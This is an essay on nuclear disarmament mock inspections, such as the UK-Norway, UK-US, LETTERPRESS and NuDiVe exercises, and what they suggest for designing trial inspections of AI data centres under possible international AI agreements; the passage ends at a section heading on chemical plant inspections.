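# Nuclear disarmament mock inspections as templates for trial inspections of AI data centres

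## Why states rehearse inspections, and what a data centre has in common with a warhead plant

A mock inspection is a rehearsal of a treaty inspection. Teams play the inspected country and its inspectors under an invented agreement, often with a harmless stand-in for the weapon. Governments have run them since the 1960s, mainly to learn whether outsiders could confirm that a country had taken a nuclear warhead apart. Researchers who study agreements on artificial intelligence now want similar trials in data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI models.

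In both kinds of inspection, the best evidence is what the other side is not allowed, or not willing, to show. An inspector who could open a warhead and measure its parts would soon know whether it was genuine, but would also learn much of its design. Similarly, copying an AI model and its training records would let an inspector check most claims about the model, but would also give the inspector the model itself.

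In an inspection, the host is the party whose site the inspectors visit and whose secrets need protection. The inspectors test the host's declaration, a formal statement of what it has or does. Managed access means agreed procedures that let people without security clearance into a sensitive site while limiting what they can see, carry and record. For example, they might search a room before and after secret work, but never during it. An information barrier is equipment, used under agreed procedures, that measures something secret and releases only an agreed result, usually pass or fail. It might show whether a closed box holds more than a set mass of plutonium, without revealing the actual mass. Chain of custody is unbroken evidence, much of it from tags and seals, that nobody has swapped, opened or removed an item between checks.

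### Why warhead design is secret twice over

States keep warhead designs secret for national security, and also because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Article I bars the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from handing over nuclear weapons and commits them "not in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" other states to make them. Article II bars states without nuclear weapons from receiving them or seeking help in making them. The treaty therefore limits what a country could show foreign inspectors, even if it wanted to be open with them.

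*Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012) reviewed the British research programme for the Pugwash group of scientists. States differ on how far the treaty's limit reaches. Under the common reading, inspectors may not pass on anything they learn about a weapon's design. Under Britain's stricter reading, the inspection must not reveal any design information to the inspectors. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, British planners also considered the threat from terrorists, and concluded that nobody involved in the process should learn the design, whatever their nationality or employer.

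A detailed gamma-ray spectrum, taken a metre or two from a warhead, would show which isotopes the warhead contains, but it would also give away much about its geometry. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's warheads, doesn't think showing inspectors only a few slices of the spectrum would solve this. Anderson and colleagues report its view as "If it's useful, it's too sensitive to give away."

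This strictness about disclosure is fairly recent. Before 1968, American planners treated disclosure as negotiable between the parties, and in 1989 the Soviet side let American scientists record a full spectrum from a warhead aboard a cruiser. The British programme started from an assumption of zero disclosure, but even it allowed arguments for an exception if adequate verification proved impossible without one.

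### Inside an AI data centre

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, by Ardestani, Piga and colleagues at Meta (2026), describes one site in unusual detail. The 150-megawatt installation has five buildings and 83,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic of AI. Each rack, a tall cabinet, holds 36 accelerators, and cables join two racks into a pod whose 72 chips work closely together. That makes roughly 2,300 accelerator racks. Each has two racks of cooling equipment alongside it, so most of the racks a visitor would see hold cooling equipment rather than chips.

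Two networks connect the chips. The back-end network moves data between accelerators, at 800 gigabits per second per accelerator, so that thousands can work on the same job. A slower front-end network links them to everything else, including ordinary servers that prepare data and the storage that holds it. Training datasets can reach petabytes (millions of gigabytes), according to *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026). Electricity passes through a hierarchy of switchboards to panels that each feed a few racks. Meta's engineers trust the meters on those panels more than the ones inside the racks, which consistently read high. That difference would matter to an inspector checking a declaration against power use.

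By late 2026 Meta's site was far from the largest. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts in operation, more than the city of San Diego draws on average. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A one-gigawatt site might hold 8,000 racks and cost $35–60 billion to build, based on figures in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

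The chips in Meta's cluster can do either of the two main kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training makes a model by running huge quantities of text and other data through a network of numbers, called weights, and adjusting the weights until the output improves. Inference uses the finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer's question.

The owner most needs to protect the weights, because anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. A rival could also profit from the code, the choice of data and the many small tricks that make a large training run succeed. Customers' data needs protection too, since it passes through the machines during inference. The owner also has to keep the site secure, and a map of the building and its guards would help a saboteur as well as a spy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*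 (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres off military bases, partly because inspectors there might see secrets that have nothing to do with AI.

No international agreement sets rules for inspectors to check at AI data centres, so the examples here come from proposals. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a possible rule that computer code may make up no more than 5% of a model's training data, and that the finished model must score below a threshold on tests of AI research ability. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest a requirement to test new models, before wide deployment, for how much they help people trying to make weapons of mass destruction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further and would move the vast majority of AI chips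 into monitored facilities. Seven of the eight proposals reviewed in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) include on-site inspectors.

### Where the two cases part

The fissile core of a warhead, the part made of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, emits radiation and can only be in one place, so inspectors who follow it to its destruction learn something about what the host still possesses. They learn very little from watching a host delete an AI model's weights, because the weights are a file that can be copied. The host could have sent a copy abroad the week before and still pass every check in the building. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge it extremely difficult for anyone to show credibly that data has not been copied. The accelerators, and the work they do, are more promising to follow.

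Digital copying also helps inspectors, because a trusted machine can re-run a computation to check the result, whereas nobody can dismantle the same warhead twice. A computer can also reduce any file to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out requirements for a device that captures all traffic in and out of a cluster and gives the inspecting side only hashes. The owner keeps the data and has to produce it for a separate, secure check if challenged. The design does not deal with hidden transmitters, so someone still has to search the building for them.

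Data centres can also change what they are doing much faster than warhead plants. Dismantling a warhead takes weeks or months, in a cell that holds one weapon at a time. An accelerator can switch from answering customers to training a new model within minutes, and the hardware looks the same throughout. Harack and colleagues describe computation as universal and fungible, meaning that any suitable chip could have done a given piece of work. Physical traces are also hard to interpret. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the electric current a chip draws matches a recorded library of declared workloads. The check worked when the library held every declared workload, but when one was missing, the monitor either raised false alarms or missed hidden training. The test used one small model on one chip, with workloads the experimenters controlled. A commercial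 site has thousands of chips and a constantly changing list of jobs, so an inspector sees only what is running during the visit, and the rest of the evidence has to come from records.

Finally, data centres usually belong to companies, which can lobby against inspections. Warhead plants work for governments, which can order them to admit inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the American pharmaceutical industry campaigned in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. The convention still has no such protocol. The paper concludes that inspections should cover only the largest clusters and be designed from the start to protect trade secrets. I don't think private ownership makes inspections unworkable, though.

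Many private nuclear-energy companies already admit international inspectors. No equivalent of Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids an AI company from showing an inspector its weights. The company's reluctance is based on commercial or national security concerns, so access to the weights is still negotiable, unlike access to warhead designs.

### What the nuclear record supports

The fullest comparison of the two fields is by Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, who went through the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the American-Soviet and American-Russian limits on missiles and bombers, and the test bans. In each group the strongest verification system in wide use has no known major failure, though weaker predecessors did fail. Baker's conclusion is one of qualified optimism. For rules on training that needs very large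 numbers of specialised chips, the foreseeable problems of verification would shrink to a size that nuclear arms control has already managed, provided that states make two preparations:

- They need methods of checking that AI hardware complies with the rules, once inspectors have access, that protect privacy, are secure and come at an acceptable price.
- They need an initial, incomplete verification system, with enough legal authority and precedent behind it that they can close its gaps quickly when the political will arrives.

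Baker's evidence on secrecy is encouraging. States accepted cameras and inspectors close to centrifuges whose designs were secret. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host opened the front ends of its missiles but put soft covers over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning their shape.

But these treaties involved counting missiles, bombers and nuclear material, or listening for explosions. None required inspectors to confirm that a particular secret object was a warhead and then follow it through dismantlement, a task much closer to inspecting a secret model on a company's chips. That task has only been tried in exercises. Baker also lists differences that weaken the analogy. Uranium enrichment scatters particles that an inspector can pick up with a cloth, but AI training leaves no obvious equivalent. Nuclear inspectors have never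 had to establish what a computer was doing. It is also unclear how much sensitive information AI inspectors would need. On the other hand, only a few firms can make the best chips, so new chips are easier to track than uranium.

Later work has advanced Baker's first preparation but not completed it. Baker and colleagues split verification into four tasks: confirming that declared computing happened as described, confirming that declared models have the required properties, confirming that a known data centre has no large undeclared uses, and finding undeclared data centres. They propose six largely independent sources of evidence: security features inside chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The parts that depend on chips and devices will probably remain possible to evade until research advances, so Baker and colleagues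 call for pilot programmes and for red teams that try to defeat the system. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today, but could be after about five years of serious effort.

Inspecting a declared site can help with the first three of those tasks, but it cannot find a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection of hidden capacity to fail first as the number of chips needed for dangerous work falls.

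*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as deployable now, but cites an assessment that the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and monitoring designed to catch active deception, are not yet feasible. The two ratings are compatible because sending inspectors into a declared site is easy, but it is still unclear what they could establish if the host were trying to deceive them.

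### What a rehearsal is for

Faults in a verification system are hard to fix once a treaty depends on it. The early safeguards agreements of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, concentrated on declared facilities, partly because negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had come close to building a nuclear weapon, with some of the work done in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. The remedy included a new protocol that each state had to ratify separately, and Baker notes that its adoption was slow and remains incomplete.

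A mock inspection can reveal that kind of fault while it is still easy to fix. In Field Test 34, an American exercise of 1967, inspectors with the least access judged fewer than half of the presented weapons correctly, but no treaty depended on their answers. The host also learns from the exercise, because its security staff can review what the visitors saw and recorded and work out what leaked. For AI, a rehearsal would serve both of Baker's preparations by testing the methods at a working site and giving companies and governments some experience of inspection while little is at stake.

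A mock inspection also lets the organisers mark the inspectors' answers, because the organisers know which objects were fake and which rules the host's team broke. After a real inspection, only the host knows whether the inspectors reached the right verdict.

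## How the nuclear exercises were staged

Before a mock inspection, the organisers write a treaty, choose an object to stand in for the warhead, find a building and assign roles. They also decide which parts of the inspection the teams will carry out and which they will only pretend to have done, or play "notionally", as planners call it. Since 2000 Britain has rehearsed warhead inspections with Norway and, with less publicity, the United States. Larger groups of countries later built on both sets of exercises.

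### Torland and Luvania

In 2005 Britain offered to work on verification with any interested country without nuclear weapons. Norway accepted, and from 2007 scientists from four Norwegian laboratories planned exercises with the British defence ministry and the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE). VERTIC, a non-governmental group that specialises in treaty verification, joined as an independent observer. No nuclear-armed state had tried to collaborate with a non-nuclear one in this field before, according to Norway and the United Kingdom (2010).

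The planners invented two countries, the Kingdom of Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and the Republic of Luvania, which had none. Torland declared that it would dismantle its last ten Odin gravity bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantlement of one. Luvania's inspectors would make a familiarisation visit, to see the site and agree what they could do there, and later a monitoring visit to follow the dismantlement. Their job would end when the bomb's pit, its notional fissile core, reached a monitored store.

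The imaginary treaty gave Torland no right to inspect Luvania in return, and during negotiations the Luvanians reminded their hosts that Torland had asked for the inspection. This slightly weakened Torland's bargaining position. Two rivals inspecting each other would probably have bargained differently.

The planners' other choices were mostly about secrecy. Norway played Torland, the nuclear-armed state, so the people guarding Torland's secrets had no real warhead secrets to reveal. Swapping roles also let each side see the problem from the other's position. The exercises took place in Norway, in a mock weapons laboratory that the planners put together from parts that any nuclear weapons complex might contain. They used a cobalt-60 source in place of plutonium.

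Britain and Norway had each built a prototype information barrier to a joint design, with software that turned on a green light when it identified cobalt-60. Because the exercise used cobalt, the teams could test whether such a device was usable during an inspection, but not whether it would identify weapons plutonium.

The familiarisation visit took place in December 2008 and the monitoring visit in June 2009. In June the hosts dismantled the Odin in stages over several days, presenting the radioactive item in a different sealed container at each agreed point and storing it securely overnight. The exercise was meant to give an overview of the whole process, so the teams carried out some parts only notionally, including the security cameras and the approval of inspection equipment. After the December visit, the two sides still had to agree on many details, from floor plans to serial numbers,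 before monitoring could start, although both had thought the visit settled most questions. The inspectors finished highly confident that they had followed the declared item through the plant, though not that it was an Odin bomb.

*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes a much narrower exercise that the partners planned for December 2010. This time Britain hosted the exercise at an AWE site, and Norway acted as the inspector. The building was not used for real dismantlement, but AWE set up checkpoints and controls like those of a weapons plant. The inspectors made only a familiarisation visit, to the building where warheads would arrive and wait. They had to understand the route through it, look at the containers, try out seals and work out how to use a radiation detector there. The organisers told the hosts to put security first and to respond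 to requests without volunteering help.

The inspectors learned much less from this visit. The hosts gave them no building plans, would not discuss how the containers were made, and described the building in ambiguous terms. The inspectors left unsure how the operations they had heard about fitted into the dismantlement, and they could not develop a suitable inspection strategy. Plant (2019), in *The Disarmament Laboratory*, a history of the British programme, reports that Norwegian participants saw this exercise as a turning point because it persuaded them that the security problems their British colleagues kept raising were genuine. But the organisers had changed the site, the roles, the scope and the host's instructions all at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from the real site and how much from telling the hosts not to be forthcoming.

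From 2013 the partners also ran student exercises, designed with King's College London, to study what builds confidence in an inspection. By April 2015 they had run six, with participants from universities in Egypt, Germany, Russia, South Africa, Britain and the United States. According to Plant, the exercises took place at facilities associated with a research reactor in Kjeller, Norway.

### Rehearsals in real weapons plants

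Britain and the United States could go further because their 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement authorises them to exchange classified information about nuclear weapons. The *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* (2015), published by NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, treats the agreement as a safety net. If a cover slipped or a detector revealed too much, the information would go to people whom the agreement already allowed to have it and who had to protect it. The teams could therefore test methods of keeping secrets in a working plant before anyone knew whether they worked.

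The cooperation began in October 2000, and in April 2001 scientists from both countries took measurements on real British warheads and their components. The two governments did not present this work jointly to the international community until 2014. Plant attributes this delay partly to the politics of the Bush administration, which was ambivalent or hostile towards verification that relied on more than a country's own intelligence.

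The first exercise took place in May 2002 at Burghfield, where Britain assembles and dismantles its warheads. An American team played a foreign delegation on a familiarisation visit ahead of an agreement on monitored dismantlement. The hosts had to show that the plant matched their declaration without revealing secrets. The visitors had to learn as much as they could and spot the hosts' mistakes. The planners drew on ordinary regulatory inspections and on practice inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention. At first, minor issues escalated into disagreement and mistrust, but the teams later began to compromise.

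In February 2006 the two countries moved to Pantex, the American assembly plant in Texas. The visitors had a more definite task this time. They had to collect enough information to write a monitoring protocol for removing 200 cores, called "Pit X", from a weapon called "System X". They visited every relevant area, from where warheads arrive to where their parts are stored. The scenario called for an unclassified visit, but NNSA's report concludes that the hosts could not have given this much access on an unclassified visit. Inspectors from a country without an agreement allowing classified access would have seen less, so the exercise is weaker evidence about them.

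The exercise of September 2008, code-named PG, was the first in the series to rehearse the monitoring itself. Over two weeks at Burghfield, inspectors followed the dismantlement of two declared warheads, one based on uranium and one on plutonium. Much of the exercise was still improvised. A physicist from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did the work of an information barrier by hand, and the teams sometimes had to step out of their roles to agree on assumptions before continuing. The organisers concluded that future teams should arrive with written inspection procedures.

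The Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise ended with a monitoring visit to Burghfield in November 2011. For 18 months beforehand, two teams played fictional nuclear-armed countries negotiating a treaty and its protocol. Joint working groups went through the methods for measuring radiation and keeping chain of custody, and the inspectors made a familiarisation visit. During the monitoring visit, the hosts took apart a detailed mock-up of a nuclear device, with real fissile material and simulated explosives, in an operational nuclear facility.

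The long negotiation tested whether the two sides could agree on workable rules at all, which an exercise with a ready-made rulebook can't do. It also gave both sides time to examine proposed equipment, which brought out the conflict between a host who must certify that a device is safe and an inspector who must authenticate it. The drafts were meant to be reusable in later exercises. Plant credits the 2011 exercise with shaping British thinking on dismantlement very substantially in the following years. But preparing for one visit took 18 months, which is a long time even for close allies.

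### LETTERPRESS and the Quad

In 2015 Britain, the United States, Norway and Sweden formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. They planned a realistic, repeatable exercise using objects that resembled weapons but revealed nothing useful for making one. The planners split into five groups: management, protocol, simulation, technology and training (Smartt, *An Overview of Chain of Custody Options for LETTERPRESS*).

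After two years of preparation, the four countries ran the two-week LETTERPRESS exercise in October 2017 at RAF Honington, a former nuclear weapons base in England where much of the old infrastructure was still standing. The teams handled casings and containers from the WE177, a retired British nuclear bomb. According to Plant, this was the first time the United States had done verification research with countries without nuclear weapons.

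Earlier exercises had concentrated on dismantlement, but LETTERPRESS dealt with the period between a warhead's removal from deployment and its delivery for dismantlement. The Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018) adds that the teams simulated checks on warheads that would stay in service and tested ways to confirm that the host's declaration of the site was complete. The organisers wanted to give players experience of inspecting, find places where new technology or changes in the host's routine would help, and practise drafting procedures. Plant considers the scenario more relevant to present-day arms control, since states might agree to monitor the withdrawal of warheads well before they agree to dismantle them under inspection.

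Outsiders cannot easily judge how well LETTERPRESS worked, because the partners gave only very general briefings and had published no detailed report by October 2019. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (Benz, Allen and colleagues, 2019) calls the multinational inspection body a success within the game, and a senior Swedish participant told Plant that no other two weeks had been as instructive. Plant doubted that the partners would repeat the exercise, given its cost and the small British budget.

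The Quad held another exercise with a different purpose. Norway's radiation and nuclear safety authority says it followed several years of planning (DSA 2024). About 40 people from the four countries took part at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, where a facility no longer in daily use stood in for a plant that makes and dismantles nuclear weapons. This exercise added continuous monitoring to check that the host was not secretly producing or maintaining weapons between visits. It is the nuclear scenario closest to a data centre, where the host can change what the machines are doing as soon as the inspectors have left.

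### The International Partnership and NuDiVe

The American State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, launched the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification in December 2014. By 2024 it had grown to 30 countries and the European Union, according to Switzerland and the United States' *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2024). The paper lists Brazil, Nigeria, Japan and Kazakhstan among the members. The only nuclear-armed states it lists are the United States, Britain and France, which leaves out Russia and China.

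The European Leadership Network's *10 at 10* (2024) dates the Partnership's first phase to 2015–2017 and its second to 2018–2019. In the first, members divided the dismantlement of a warhead into 14 steps. In the second, they practised some of those steps in five exercises and technology demonstrations. According to NTI's description of the plans, Japan led a walkthrough of step 14, the disposition of what remains of the weapon, and France and Germany prepared a live exercise on step 8, the dismantlement itself. In Belgium, 30 scientists from ten countries spent ten days testing ways to detect the presence or absence of nuclear material.

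For the third phase, which began in 2020, members wrote scenarios about an invented nuclear-armed state called Ipindovia. One working group studied how to verify that it was cutting its arsenal from 500 warheads to none, and another studied how to verify that it stayed at 500. Members planned to finish this phase in 2025 and hoped to start a fourth in early 2026.

The French-German NuDiVe exercise took place at the Jülich research centre in Germany in September 2019 and again from 4 to 8 April 2022. The first round concentrated on procedures, and the second added more advanced equipment, including a gamma-ray imaging camera. In the 2022 scenario, a treaty required the fictional country of Ipindovia to cut its arsenal from 1,000 warheads to 500. Experts from 11 countries played the hosts and inspectors as one warhead was dismantled. A source of californium and barium simulated about 50 grams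 of plutonium. The building could not handle explosives, so in the scenario the warhead arrived with its explosives already removed.

To save time, the organisers of the 2022 NuDiVe exercise assumed that inspectors had already watched several dismantlements at the site, so the cameras, the radiation portal and some of the seals could be in place from the start. To help keep the teams in character, hosts and inspectors stayed in different hotels, travelled separately and ate lunch at separate tables in the same room. An independent evaluation team observed both teams, questioned them and read their reports.

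The teams worked from a one-page chart of the inspection's steps, a guide that turned each step into a checklist, and longer descriptions of individual actions and possible mishaps. After the 2019 exercise, evaluators recommended more flexibility, so in 2022 the organisers allowed the two team leaders to change the order of steps by agreement. Team members then made changes on the spot without consulting their leaders. One change left an unsealed container poorly observed, and the inspectors refused to confirm that no material had gone missing. After this exercise, the evaluators recommended following procedures strictly and having a controller with authority to step in.

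Poor preparation may have been a bigger problem than the flexibility, which a better-prepared team might have managed without trouble. Before the 2019 exercise, the teams had met in person several times and gone through the documents together, but the pandemic prevented this in 2022. Several participants described themselves as novices in verification, and the organisers had wrongly assumed that everyone would study the procedures on their own. The checklist and the longer descriptions also gave conflicting numbers of people for some tasks, which caused repeated arguments.

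Many of these rules began in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an inspection without a site or equipment. NuDiVe's organisers revised their procedures several times through tabletop sessions and dry runs. Tabletop exercises are less useful for finding practical problems. In NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*, the leader of one NuDiVe inspection team recalls unforeseen problems, such as managing time, and doubts that anyone could have learned those lessons at a desk.

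The Partnership carried out a second measurement campaign in Belgium in 2023. The Menzingen Verification Experiment, held in Switzerland the same year, drew on the Partnership's work.

### Realism, numbers and scope

| Exercise | Place | Players | Object | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarisation visit, May 2002 | Burghfield, working plant | Britain hosts, US visits | The plant itself | Can foreign visitors enter without learning secrets? |
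| Familiarisation exercise, February 2006 | Pantex, working plant | US hosts, Britain visits | "Pit X" and the route it takes | Can visitors learn enough to write a monitoring protocol? |
| PG, September 2008, two weeks | Burghfield | Britain hosts, US inspects | Two declared warheads | Chain of custody in a working plant |
| UK–Norway, December 2008 and June 2009 | Mock plant in Norway | Norway hosts, Britain inspects | Cobalt-60 in a mock bomb | Overview of the whole process |
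| UK–Norway, December 2010 | AWE site, outside the dismantlement area | Britain hosts, Norway inspects | Exercise container | Effect of strict security on one familiarisation visit |
| Warhead Monitored Dismantlement, November 2011 | Burghfield | Britain hosts, US inspects | Mock-up with real fissile material | Full monitoring under negotiated rules |
| LETTERPRESS, October 2017, two weeks | Former base, RAF Honington | Britain, US, Norway, Sweden | WE177 casings and containers | Monitoring between deployment and dismantlement |
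| NuDiVe, September 2019 | Jülich laboratory | Members of the Partnership | Californium and barium source | Procedures for the dismantlement step |
| NuDiVe, April 2022, five days | Jülich laboratory | Experts from 11 countries | The same source | The same step with more advanced equipment |
| Later Quad exercise, reported 2024 | Disused facility at Sandia | Britain, US, Norway, Sweden | Simulated weapons plant | Continuous monitoring |

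The more realistic an exercise was, the fewer people could take part in it or read about it. Using real fissile material in a working weapons plant was possible only between two allies with a special agreement, and the public got a summary years later. NuDiVe used a harmless source in a civilian laboratory, and its organisers published nearly everything, including the checklists. LETTERPRESS was a useful compromise that used obsolete casings on a disused base, although its detailed results stayed private.

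Organisers of a data-centre trial would find it easier to choose an object to inspect. Cobalt-60 is a poor imitation of plutonium, but an AI model with public weights runs on the same accelerators as a secret one and does the same kinds of work, and inspectors could handle it freely. The trial would still need to protect other secrets in the building, such as the owner's code, its customers' data and the security arrangements. For a trial in a working hall, the company could first recruit inspectors from staff or contractors who already have access to those secrets. Like the American visitors to Burghfield, they could test protective measures that might fail.

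Adding countries seems to make an exercise slower to prepare and harder to run. The Quad spent two years planning, and NuDiVe's teams didn't know each other well. But with more countries involved, more governments can believe the result. Norway and the United Kingdom thought that involving states without nuclear weapons was vital for wide acceptance, and the British participants found that their Norwegian colleagues challenged long-standing opinions. The Partnership's work still can't show how Russian or Chinese officials would behave as hosts. An AI trial run entirely by American companies and inspectors would have the same weakness as evidence for an international agreement.

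How much of the process an exercise should cover depends partly on when it is held. Britain and Norway deliberately started with a rough run through the whole process, then picked out problems for closer study. The 2009 exercise covered every stage, and the teams discovered how hard it was to move notes, photographs and equipment between secure and ordinary areas. They could easily have missed this if they had tested each device separately. The 2010 exercise covered a single building and showed in more detail how withholding information about one container could stop inspectors from choosing a seal for it. A data-centre programme could follow the same order, with a first run from declaration to verdict on a small cluster, then separate trials of difficult steps such as sampled recomputation, in which trusted machines re-run a random selection of the declared workloads.

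## Managed access: letting inspectors into a secret building

In the June 2009 exercise, both teams met each morning at the Inspector Station, a room in the low-security part of Torland's mock weapons laboratory, to go through the day's dismantlement work and the checks that would accompany it. The Luvanian inspectors could do more or less as they liked there, including negotiating, writing their report and analysing data with their own equipment. After the meeting, the hosts led them through a control point into the high-security area, where the rules were much stricter.

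Norway and the United Kingdom describe how inspectors entered the secret building in their mock inspection. The inspectors had sent short CVs in advance for a notional security check, and guards compared these with proof of identity at each entry. The inspectors gave up phones, watches and anything else that might hide a recorder. They notionally changed into clothes supplied by Torland, the fictional host state, and guards searched them with a metal detector. Just before the door, the hosts issued pens and numbered notepads, which they collected on the way out and checked for secrets.

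Inside, escorts and guards kept the inspectors to agreed places and tasks. Markings on the site showed where they could not go, and shrouds covered objects that might reveal sensitive information. Torland's staff took the measurements and applied the seals while the inspectors watched. The two teams then held the data jointly until Torland released it to the Inspector Station. The partners thought that a real host would probably release handwritten notes and photographs of seals, but not computers or complex data files.

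Torland did not have enough staff, so the same people had to guard the inspectors and help them, and some were confused about their responsibilities. At times the inspectors outnumbered their hosts, and some inspectors could take measurements unsupervised. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest making each escort responsible for an activity, an object or an area, so that escorts only need to learn the rules for their own part. This might take more people, though, and where safety rules limit the number of people in a room, an extra escort could take an inspector's place.

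The shrouds were a harder problem, and the partners had no solution. Some of them covered tools that the hosts needed for the dismantlement, so the inspectors couldn't seal them shut. An unsealed cover could hide a shielded radioactive source, or a container for taking material out of the building.

The two teams became friendlier during the week, even as the inspectors asked for more than had been agreed and the hosts responded more firmly. Both teams finished highly confident that they had met their obligations, despite what the partners call obvious weaknesses in the inspection methods and the host's security. Some of that confidence probably came from the good relations between the teams.

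### When the host puts security first

In the December 2010 exercise, the hosts played a team that put security first and was inexperienced with inspections. The first day was for negotiation, the second for the visit and the third mostly for discussion. The Norwegian inspectors arrived with draft procedures and an outline of their report, expecting a full briefing and plans of the building. Torland replied that the layout was part of the site's physical protection, so it could not release any maps. It also barred everyone, including its own staff, from taking GPS readings, and would not describe the vehicles that carried warheads or say when they ran.

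Visits to the building were limited to 75 minutes and four inspectors at a time, so the team had to go in two groups. Torland justified these limits with rules on explosives and radiation, but it also wanted them because short visits by small groups are easier to control. Inspectors will often face such mixed motives, and can't easily tell how much of a restriction is about safety.

The teams also discovered that they meant different things by "the facility". The inspectors meant the room that held the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, including the area where visitors put on protective clothing, so changing clothes used up a significant part of the 75 minutes. There had been an earlier misunderstanding about the building's purpose, because the documents did not make clear that it was a reception area for inspections rather than a long-term store.

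Once inside, the inspectors had to stay on set walkways, away from the walls and the container, although one of them could approach to check the seals. They could not explore the building or see into adjoining areas, so they never identified the routes the host might have used to divert material. Norway and the United Kingdom report that the team met the formal objectives of the visit but had little confidence in the results.

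The 2010 exercise shows that a host can keep its promises about access and still leave capable inspectors with very little information. Some of the Norwegians had inspected for the Chemical Weapons Convention or for nuclear safeguards, so inexperience doesn't explain this well. The partners also concluded that a cooperative, proactive host helps an inspection and raises confidence in it. This is plausible, but comparing the two exercises can't confirm it, because the site, roles and scope changed along with the host's instructions. The planners of the second exercise also aimed to make security as intrusive as possible and accepted that the inspectors might leave dissatisfied.

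Each kind of exercise was run only once, so nobody knows how much the results would have varied between teams given the same instructions. A fairer test would send similar teams through the same building and change only the host's instructions. Even then, higher confidence among the inspectors would not mean they were harder to fool.

Looking back in 2015, Norway and the United Kingdom put less weight on goodwill. A host may stop cooperating, and they think only clear, agreed procedures can reduce that risk. Improvising tends to make it worse, because a nervous host imposes more restrictions. They recommend long discussions before anyone enters a site, then several visits while the two sides work out the procedures. Changes to a plant's normal routine may also need approval from domestic regulators, which takes time.

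They also suggest asking why each piece of information is classified. A host can disclose some of a site's physical protection and then change the arrangements to compensate, which it can't do with a warhead's design. This distinction is also useful for an AI company, which can move a camera or change a guard's route after the inspectors leave but can't take back a copy of its model weights.

### What staff may tell the visitors

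The two familiarisation visits by Britain and the United States tested different rules for conversation. At Burghfield in 2002, the hosts briefed selected staff from the key areas and let them answer questions in their own words, within limits. This made accidental disclosure more likely, but the hosts hoped that talking to people who knew the work would reassure the visitors. According to NNSA, the American team asked some searching questions and nobody gave away anything sensitive.

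In 2006, Pantex wrote its answers in advance so that security staff could review them. The British visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real plant workers. Their confidence grew as the hosts gave more information in response to questions.

The Burghfield method looks better on this evidence, but the exercises took place at different plants, and the Pantex visit covered much more of the dismantlement process. An accidental disclosure between these two allies would also have done little harm. A company would take a bigger risk by admitting an inspector who might later work for a competitor. It could reduce that risk by having staff who know the equipment but not the models answer the inspector's questions. A technician who replaces failed accelerators can explain a rack convincingly without knowing how the company trains its AI.

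### When harmless answers add up

Hosts usually consider requests one at a time. In the 2009 exercise, the hosts realised that a set of answers could be sensitive even if each answer was harmless. Norway and the United Kingdom suggest that a host might agree to requests only "in principle" until it has seen all of them. This would leave inspectors unsure of their plan until late in the negotiation.

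In a data centre, the sum might be quite easy to do. Suppose an inspector counts enough racks to estimate that a cluster has 80,000 accelerators. A label gives the chip model, whose published specification is 10^15 operations per second, and a technician mentions that the current training job has run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. If the chips achieve 40% of their maximum speed, the total is:

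80,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.5 × 10^26 operations

The numbers are invented, but a competitor could use the method to get a good idea of how much computing went into the model. None of the three facts would be very revealing on its own. The host therefore needs to list the conclusions it wants to protect, as well as its secret objects and documents, and someone has to check the inspectors' combined notes against the list of conclusions. If the agreement limits the computing used for training, the host can't keep this total entirely secret, so the two sides would have to decide how precisely the inspectors may know it.

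### Trial inspections of chemical plants

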